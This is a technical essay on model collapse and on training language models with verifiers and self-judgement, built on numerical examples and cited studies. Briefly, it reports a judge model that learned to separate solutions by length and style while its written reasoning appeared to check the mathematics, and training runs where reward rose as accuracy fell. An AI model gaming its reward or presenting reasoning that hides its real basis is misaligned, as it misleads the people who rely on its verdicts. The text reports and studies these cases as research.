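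$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t=\sigma^2\left[1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^T\right],$$

or 63 after 100 rounds. The average fitted variance and the variance of the mean always add up to 100, so whatever spread the model loses turns into error in its mean. Eventually the model produces almost the same value every time, and that value is typically as far from the true mean as a single random observation.

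Most runs fall below the average of 37 percent, which a few unusual runs pull up, and the median is about 13 percent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) simulates a version in which the analyst knows the mean, so the estimated variance is right on average in every round. Even so, the fitted variance was below a twentieth of the true value in about 10 percent of runs after 100 rounds of 100 draws, and in over 70 percent after 500 rounds. In the most extreme of the 10,000 runs, it had grown to more than 10,000 times the true value.

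### Why rare outcomes vanish first

A smaller variance affects the extremes most. If the mean stayed at 50 while the variance fell to 37, the share of values above 60 would fall from 15.9 to 4.9 percent, but the share above 80 would fall by a factor of nearly 4,000.

When data fall into categories, rare categories can disappear altogether. Suppose a generator learns the proportions of different types of customer message from a sample of 100, and each later generator learns them from 100 messages produced by the one before. A type that makes up 1 percent of messages has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample, compared with 0.003 percent for a type that makes up 10 percent. The generator gives an absent type a probability of zero, so it can never return. After ten rounds, the 1 percent type has disappeared in about 84 percent of runs. Its average share over all runs is still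 1 percent, because it has become more common in the runs where it survives.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that total collapse, where only one outcome remains, takes a number of rounds proportional to the size of the dataset. They estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. But a larger dataset doesn't protect rare items in this way, because an item that appears only once on average has the same 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round whether the dataset contains 100 records or a quadrillion.

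### When the rounds accumulate

Now suppose the analyst keeps the real data and adds 100 draws from the latest model in each round. In round $k$, the new batch makes up a fraction $1/k$ of the file. Its average is the previous estimate $\hat\mu_{k-1}$ plus a fresh error $e_k$, so

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{(k-1)\hat\mu_{k-1}+(\hat\mu_{k-1}+e_k)}{k}=\hat\mu_{k-1}+\frac{e_k}{k}.$$

Dividing an error by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$. After $T$ rounds, the variance of the mean is therefore

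$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{T^2}\right)<\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, the effective sample size never falls below 60, even though the share of real data in the file shrinks towards zero. The table compares this with other ways of building the file, again with a known standard deviation of 10.

| Training file | Variance, round 2 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
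|---|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from the last model | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Draws from the last model only, 100 more each round | 1.50 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Everything so far plus 100 new draws | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| 100 records picked at random from everything so far | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.90 |
| The 100 real observations plus 100 draws from the last model | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Keeping the real data matters more than having a large file. The file in the second row is as large as the one in the third, but the variance keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. No method brings the variance below 1, its value with the real data alone, so the synthetic data brings no gain even when a method avoids collapse.

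### How far the bound extends

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the $\pi^2/6$ bound for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a large family of standard models, including logistic regression. They also showed that the error in this family grows in proportion to the number of rounds when each batch replaces the last.

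The proof requires that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round, that the model family contains the true model, and that the estimator's error behaves like an average over the records, as it does for maximum likelihood in large samples. The batches must also be large compared with the number of rounds.

A bias that does not shrink with more data breaks the bound. Suppose every fit comes out 0.1 points too high. After 100 rounds of replacement, the estimate is 10 points too high on average. With accumulation, the bias is

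$$0.1\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\right)=0.52.$$

That is much better, but it still grows without limit. Samplers that favour probable outputs could introduce this kind of bias in every round.

Dey and Donoho fix the number of rounds and let the batches grow, so the real data always keep a fixed share of the file. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a result that holds even as this share goes to zero. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ records per round, maximum likelihood with accumulated data ends up, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within a distance

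$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true parameters, where $C$ is a constant. The bound is the same for any number of rounds, as long as $n$ grows at least as fast as roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of that number.

The theorem requires that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, that all models in the family allow the same outcomes, and that the Fisher information near the true parameters stays above some positive level in every direction. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is doubtful for large networks, where many changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged.

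They also construct cases where accumulation fails although maximum likelihood works well on real data. In one, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model family can also put some probability between 2 and 3. Half of that probability goes into a spike, which becomes extremely narrow as the probability rises. Because the largest real value falls slightly short of 1, the first fit gives values between 2 and 3 a probability of only about $1/(4n)$, but in about one run in five, at least one of the next $n$ draws lands there. A narrow spike on that value makes it enormously likely, so the second fit includes one, which requires giving the whole region a much higher probability. The second model is therefore badly wrong, even though half of its training data are real.

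That family of models has to be chosen to suit the sample size. Another of Barzilai and Shamir's examples collapses at every sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$. Both examples depend on tiny parameter changes causing huge changes in the model, and they doubt that such a failure could happen otherwise.

### How fast synthetic samples must grow

An analyst who can't keep the real data can slow the loss by drawing larger samples. If the model from round $t$ produces $c_tn$ values, the variance of the mean after $T$ rounds is

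$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac1{c_t}\right).$$

The variance stays bounded if the sum does. For example, doubling the sample each round keeps the variance below twice its first value. Sample sizes that grow in proportion to $t$ grow too slowly, but growth like $t^{1+s}$ is enough for any positive $s$. Xu and colleagues prove similar results for a broad class of estimators with little or no bias.

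If each fit has a bias about as large as its standard error, and the errors are all in the same direction, they add up instead of partly cancelling. Sample sizes must then grow faster than $t^2$. In the running example, even growth at exactly $t^2$ would require a million draws from the hundredth model.

A single run can still improve by luck. With equal batches of 100 and a known standard deviation, the second round's estimate has a 35 percent chance of being closer to the truth than the first round's. After 100 rounds, the chance is 6 percent.

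### Adding new real data each round

In all of these schemes, the only real data are the original 100 observations. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study an analyst who collects $n$ new real observations each round but can't keep the old ones, for example because of privacy law. The analyst gives the new real average a weight $w$ and the average of $m$ draws from the previous model a weight $1-w$. In the long run, the variance $V$ of the estimate satisfies

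$$V=w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\left(V+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

Solving for $V$ and minimising it gives the best constant weight, with $k=n/m$:

$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2},\qquad V=w^*\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With equal numbers of real and synthetic values, the best weight on the real values is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With 100 of each per round, this weight gives an effective sample size of 162, compared with 150 if the analyst pools them. With 100 real and 900 synthetic values per round, the best weight is 0.28 and the effective sample size is 354, compared with 190 for pooling.

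Here the synthetic data help, because they carry information from earlier real observations that the analyst no longer has. Keeping all the real data would be better. The analyst must be able to tell real from synthetic values to weight them. If the real data get a weight of less than about $1/m$, the error of the fitted variance grows without limit.

### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analyse what happens when models repeatedly relabel data for linear regression. Each of $r$ successive generators learns $d$ coefficients from $N_0$ examples labelled by the one before, with label noise of variance $\sigma_0^2$. A final learner then trains on $N$ examples from the last generator, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its error is approximately

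$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{N-d}+r\,\sigma_0^2\frac{d}{N_0-d}.$$

The learner can reduce only the first term. In one of the paper's settings, there are 300 coefficients, each generator has 600 examples, and $\sigma_0^2$ is 0.04, so each generation adds 0.04 to the error. If the learner has 1,000 examples and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the first term is 0.004. Using 100,000 examples reduces it to 0.00003 but doesn't change the generators' contribution.

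Collapse can also occur without label noise. A generator with fewer examples than coefficients cannot determine all of the coefficients, and it gives zero weight to directions that its inputs don't cover. If each generator uses new inputs and has half as many examples as coefficients, the squared size of the learned signal halves each generation, leaving about 3 percent after five generations. If all generators use the same inputs, the squared size halves only once.

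The strength of regularisation also affects the error. With a ridge penalty tuned for clean data, more synthetic data can make the error larger. Dohmatob and colleagues found this both in theory and on handwritten digits, and derived a stronger penalty that adapts to the quality of the generator.

A later paper by Dohmatob and others, *Strong Model Collapse*, considers a single round of training with a fixed share of synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite its conclusion that collapse generally persists unless this share shrinks towards zero. Estimating an average shows how this can happen. If 1 percent of the records are synthetic and their mean is off by one point, the pooled average has a squared bias of 0.0001, however many records there are. With 10,000 records, this adds only 1 percent to the squared error. But 100 million records with the same mix give a slightly less accurate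 average than a million real ones, and adding more barely improves it.

This limit exists because the generator's error stays the same as the dataset grows. In the accumulation theory, larger batches also make the generators more accurate, so the error still falls in proportion to $1/n$. The two theories assume different kinds of generator, and web text may contain outputs from both.

### The main experiments

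Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention in *Nature*. In the preprint's language-model experiment, as Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a standard text collection, and then fine-tuned each successive model on the previous model's output. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later models also began to write text that the first would never have produced.

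Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the earlier stories or was added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests drift away from a fixed source rather than from human writing. The table shows the loss on stories from the original source, where lower is better.

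| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, replacing | Round 4, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By round 10 of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91, and 9.85 at the low temperature. Larger synthetic sets did not prevent the loss from rising. When each new set of stories replaced the earlier ones but was as large as the accumulated set, the loss in round 4 was 2.18.

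Accumulation slightly improved the models, but this may be because the later ones trained for longer. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by round 4. Training on the original stories three times instead of once lowered it to 1.99.

When the same researchers trained models to generate molecular shapes, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, which left the models producing essentially one face. Details such as glasses also disappeared from the faces generated with accumulation, although the models could still represent glasses, since they reconstructed them in real photographs. A systematic error in each round could explain the slow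 rise, but the researchers did not test this.

These language models are tiny by current standards. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. Kang and colleagues used larger models but tested only one round, with a generator that had been trained on other data.

On the web, models also learn from models other than their own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. Some models in such a network receive no information from a stable source, such as real data, and they drift. In a wide range of settings, any other model collapses if and only if it learns from one of these drifting models, directly or through other models. Using some real data therefore doesn't always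 prevent collapse, because the model may also learn from an unstable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if its generator learns only from stable sources.

The amount of synthetic text matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ChatGPT alone produced about a thousandth as many words per day as humanity. They argue accumulation is the more realistic assumption for the web, because new pages don't replace old ones and developers have already stored large collections of human text.

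### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some concern the error on real data, others concern the loss of variety or the appearance of invented outputs, and one concerns how much additional data helps. The table applies five of these definitions to the normal distribution and the customer messages.

| What counts as collapse | Each round replaces the last | Rounds accumulate |
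|---|---|---|
| Any increase in error | Yes | Yes, by up to 64% |
| Error grows without limit | Depends on the variance estimate | No |
| Fitted variance shrinks to zero | Yes | No |
| Rare outcomes disappear for good | Yes | Not if the real sample contained them |
| A larger final batch stops helping | Yes | Yes |

Under replacement, a small technical choice can determine whether the error of the mean grows without limit. It does if the analyst estimates the variance by dividing by $n-1$, which makes the estimate unbiased. With maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$, the draws lose their spread fast enough that the variance of the mean never exceeds 100. In both versions, nearly all runs end with almost no variety. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error in Shumailov and colleagues' proof grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because rare values are lost, although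 the preprint defines collapse partly by that loss.

Researchers have also interpreted the same result in opposite ways. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on real faces and a growing set of synthetic ones. Its FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They considered this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. In the OPT-125M experiment, perplexity also levelled off, so the models did not collapse if collapse means that error grows without limit, but Shumailov and colleagues counted the invented text as collapse.

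Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error as long as developers keep real data and improve its quality. But they expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, which would particularly affect small groups of people, and say it is unclear how much they will lose and how quickly. The average error over all real text can stay low despite such a loss, so testing for it requires measuring rare cases separately.

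## How much can checking the outputs add?

In those experiments, each model trained on everything the previous one had produced. Developers usually check outputs first, then either train on the ones that pass or reward the model for producing them. The check can provide a signal from outside the model.

### What a verdict is worth

Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers to mathematics problems are right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 79 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the verifier accepts a share $\phi$ of right answers and $\psi$ of wrong ones, then

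$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among accepted}=\frac{\phi}{\psi}\times\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among all}.$$

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate changes nothing, however strict it is.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. In this example, a perfect verifier would provide 0.88 bits about whether an answer is right, and the imperfect one provides 0.46. If only one answer in 1,000 were right, even a perfect verifier would provide 0.01 bits on average, because its verdict would almost always be no.

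A second check with the same acceptance rates and independent mistakes multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by nine again, and 97 percent of the answers that pass both are right. Running the same fixed check twice gains nothing, because it accepts the same answers both times. Most pairs of checks fall in between. Suppose 5 percent of wrong answers contain a flaw that every available check misses, while the checks' other mistakes are independent. Then 87 percent of the answers that pass two checks are right. A third check lowers this slightly, because it rejects a tenth of the remaining right answers but few of the remaining wrong ones.

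Li and colleagues describe a judge model that learned a systematic error. In its training data, the correct solutions all came from one family of models and the incorrect ones from another, which wrote more tersely. The judge learned to tell them apart by length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and it still appeared to check the mathematics in its written reasoning. A second judge trained on the same examples would probably have made the same error. Balancing the sources of correct and incorrect solutions fixed the problem.

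### Where the verdict enters the training

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples several answers to each problem, discards the rejected ones and trains on the rest as ordinary examples. The verdict determines which answers enter the training set. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $a(x,y)$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for others, the training answers follow the distribution

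$$\pi_{\text{acc}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's chance of producing an accepted answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts the verdict into the update itself. Each sampled answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward for that problem. If two of eight answers are right, the baseline is 0.25. The right answers get a weight of $+0.75$ and the wrong ones $-0.25$, whereas rejection sampling would ignore the wrong ones.

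Both methods start in the same direction on average. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ is $\nabla p(x)$, the direction that raises the chance of acceptance fastest. The baseline mainly reduces noise. The first step of rejection sampling follows $\nabla p(x)/p(x)$, which gives hard problems more weight if each problem contributes the same number of accepted answers.

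Random mistakes by the verifier weaken the signal without changing its direction. Suppose the verifier accepts right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong answers with probability $\psi$. If the model's true accuracy is $q$, its expected reward is $\psi+(\phi-\psi)q$, so with $\phi=0.9$ and $\psi=0.1$ the average update is 0.8 times as strong as with a perfect verifier. But if the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewards that kind as much as right answers.

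Neither rejection sampling nor reinforcement learning can reinforce a right answer that the model never produces. If each answer to a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the developer samples eight, all eight are wrong 99 percent of the time. Rejection sampling then keeps nothing, and in reinforcement learning every reward equals the baseline, so the problem doesn't change the model. This fits the finding in *Phantom Gains* that models trained on their own filtered answers solved almost none of the problems that the original model had repeatedly failed. But training on easier problems can sometimes help the model solve harder ones, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

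Training can also narrow the range of right answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 20 percent of the time, by another 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. If each answer has its own score in the model, a reinforcement step raises the score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Both methods have an advantage of 0.7, so the increase is proportional to $0.2\times0.7=0.14$ for the common method and $0.1\times0.7=0.07$ for the rare one. The common method's lead therefore grows, although both receive the same reward. Rejection sampling keeps the two methods at two to one on average, but the rare method can drop out by chance when samples are small.

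Even an external check does not guarantee lasting improvement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with an automatic grader. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The share also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. A small enough step along the average update can only raise the expected reward, so large or noisy steps are a likely cause of the fall. When Lin trained this model in ten stages, it solved 11.8 percent of problems on average at the end. Stopping each stage near its peak and continuing from the best version raised that to 22.2 percent, though in only three runs. GRPO reached 20.7 percent without early stopping, but still lost about 17 points between the peak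 and the end of each stage.

### How good the verifier must be

For tasks with two possible labels, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive an exact threshold. They consider a linear classifier trained on unlimited accepted labels. It becomes as accurate as possible if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and learns the exact opposite of the right labels if the error rate is above it. Rearranging the condition shows that accepted labels only have to be right more often than wrong. With acceptance rates of 90 and 10 percent, the generator can be wrong up to 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without a check. A more flexible learner could still copy mistakes that it can predict from the input, as with the sarcastic reviews.

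In simulations with limited data, the change was gradual, and a weak verifier worked best with a moderate amount of data. Training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than training on more.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20 percent of matrices. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was that close for 60 percent of matrices. The most probable of the 50 was that close for only 19 percent, so the network could often produce a right answer but not identify it.

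A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, while a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. The new network overtook the generator once the check rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. At that point only about a third of the accepted answers were right, so the two-label threshold does not apply directly here. A wrong eigenvalue can take many values, but each example in a two-label task has only one possible wrong label.

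A model that performs a task better isn't always the better verifier. In a third experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers selected some of them for further training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting the Llama 2 summaries to which Llama 3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better, and the model trained on that selection outperformed the one that wrote the summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that selecting this way favoured easy examples. The pool also contained many more articles than Llama 2 had trained on, so the selection added new real text.

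### Many rounds with an imperfect verifier

A verifier's bias builds up when a developer repeats the cycle of generating, checking and training. Suppose the analyst from the running example fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 to the 100 real observations, and a verifier accepts a draw $x$ with probability

$$e^{-(x-c)^2/1800}.$$

It is more likely to accept values near its own centre, $c$, but accepts about 95 percent of all draws. Multiplying the normal curve by this acceptance curve gives another normal curve with mean $0.9\,\bar x+0.1\,c$. If $c=48$, one round with unlimited draws gives the same estimate as using last year's figure as a hint, with a mean squared error of 0.85. Each further round moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance towards $c$. The table gives the mean squared error when the true mean is 50.

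| Rounds | Verifier centred at 50 | Centred at 48 | Centred at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.02 | 4.54 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.82 | 10.73 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.00 | 25.00 |

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that linear regression follows the same pattern. The verifier rejects data points that lie too far from its own predictions. The first round reduces variance but may add bias, so it improves the model if the verifier is accurate enough. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's coefficients, provided the number of accepted data points keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

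The researchers tested the idea on an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in each round the researchers kept the tenth of the outputs it rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID fell to 21.17 over 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The generator improved because the verifier's selections carried information from real images it had not been trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer images improved the generator less, and the weakest ones sometimes made it worse.

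The number of examples per round matters too. In the running example, if the analyst uses only 100 accepted draws per round, the variance settles at about 4.7 even when the verifier's centre is exactly right, which is worse than using the real data alone. Each round adds sampling error, and each later round shrinks that error by a tenth. Errors from the last rounds go through few further rounds, so the analyst should save most of the draws for the end. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, derive the best schedule for this kind of problem, which here is to use 11 percent more accepted draws in each round than in the one before.

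For a broader class of models, Yang and colleagues prove that using a constant amount of data per round can leave the learner short of the best reward, while using growing amounts lets it get as close as desired. In the worst case, exponential growth needs no more resources than slower growth. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own solutions to school math problems, keeping only the solutions with the right final answer. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved with the best schedule they list of each kind.

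| Accepted solutions per round | Standard problems | One extra condition | Two extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| 25,600 every time | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Growing by 7,680 each round | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling each round | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

The theory concerns the reward the verifier gives, so if the verifier is biased, a better schedule only brings the learner closer to the wrong target.

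### When the model judges itself

A developer without an external check can ask the model to assess its own answers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that this cannot create information, and attribute the gains to saved computation. They call the process **sharpening**, in which training moves probability towards the answers the model already rates highest.

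Suppose a model begins an answer with "Let" 60 percent of the time and then chooses among three continuations equally often, so each of these complete answers has a probability of 20 percent. The other 40 percent of the time, it begins with "Since" and always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40 percent. If the model picks the most probable word at each step, it starts with "Let" and misses the most probable complete answer. Drawing five answers and keeping the most probable one finds it 92 percent of the time. A developer can then train the model on the answers kept, so that it gives them directly.

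If a model produces its top-rated answer with probability $\pi(y^\star\mid x)$, finding that answer takes $1/\pi(y^\star\mid x)$ draws on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and observes their probabilities needs a number of draws proportional to the average of $1/\pi(y^\star\mid x)$ over problems. For some families of models, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can succeed with fewer draws.

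In their experiments, keeping the most probable of 50 answers always beat taking one at random, and often beat choosing the most probable word at each step. Training on the selected answers gave accuracy 2 to 19 percent higher than the word-by-word method, but this was tested on four combinations of model and task chosen because selection had worked well on them. Selection sometimes made results worse because it favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

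Whether sharpening helps depends on how well the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this by the **generation-verification gap**, which is the accuracy of the answers a model favours when it checks them minus the accuracy of all its answers. The verifier from the first example would give a gap of 49 percentage points. For Qwen2 models answering factual questions, the gap stayed below 1 point, although the largest model answered 41 percent correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. The largest model solved 9 percent of small sudoku puzzles, and selecting the answers it favoured roughly tripled its accuracy, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing.

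Different self-checks can make partly different mistakes. For a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, two self-checks gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, and accepting only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on mathematics problems, the gap disappeared after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The model was more likely than before to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, so it had lost some of its rarer right answers. Part of the initial gain came from following the required answer format more reliably.

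Another kind of self-judging treats the most common of several answers as correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse reinforcement learning with this reward. If the most common answer to a problem stays the same during training, its probability approaches 100 percent. Suppose a model is right half the time on average, and its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the problems. Training can then raise its accuracy from 50 to 70 percent by teaching it to always give the answer that voting would have selected. On the other 30 percent of problems, the model stops giving any right answers it used to give.

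The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, and at first it matched or beat the same model trained with real answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate test with a reward for confidence, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, and the answers to only three changed between right and wrong. But training on problems the model mostly got wrong could correct its answers to other problems, perhaps because greater confidence helps wherever the model's leading answer is right.

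The reward can also push all problems towards the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training on at most 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more was not. Consider yes-or-no problems, half of them leaning each way. If the model samples three answers per problem and gives the leading answer with probability $p$, the average push towards it is

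$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push grows with $p$ until $p$ reaches 79 percent, then shrinks. A slight general tendency to say yes therefore strengthens the push on undecided problems that lean towards yes and weakens it on those that lean towards no, so the tendency reinforces itself. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and stays undecided for longer, but the shared tendency still grows at the same rate.

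In simulations, collapse began at roughly

$$N=\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln(0.096/F)}$$

problems, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem and $F$ is the push at the start. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a leading answer at 62 percent, that is about 500 problems. Ding also trained a small language model and found that removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory's forecasts for individual runs of that model were no better than always predicting collapse.

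In all these cases, the developer starts with a model that can already tell good answers from bad to some extent. The model can get worse at this if it trains on its own verdicts, as happened with the judge that ended up rejecting nearly everything in Li and colleagues' work. That judge had to infer from each conversation what a good response required, and each round of criticism looked plausible, so nothing within the process revealed the drift. Li and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and give no figures. Their information-theoretic argument explains why the judge could not learn more about the task from its own verdicts, but not why it became stricter instead of more lenient.

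Fixed criteria seem to matter more than perfectly consistent verdicts. In another test, Li and colleagues had a judge apply written criteria to 1,000 responses, 16 times each. The judge gave identical verdicts all 16 times for only 24 percent of the responses. A model trained by reinforcement learning with this judge still did well on new kinds of tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's mistakes varying at random and largely cancelling out.
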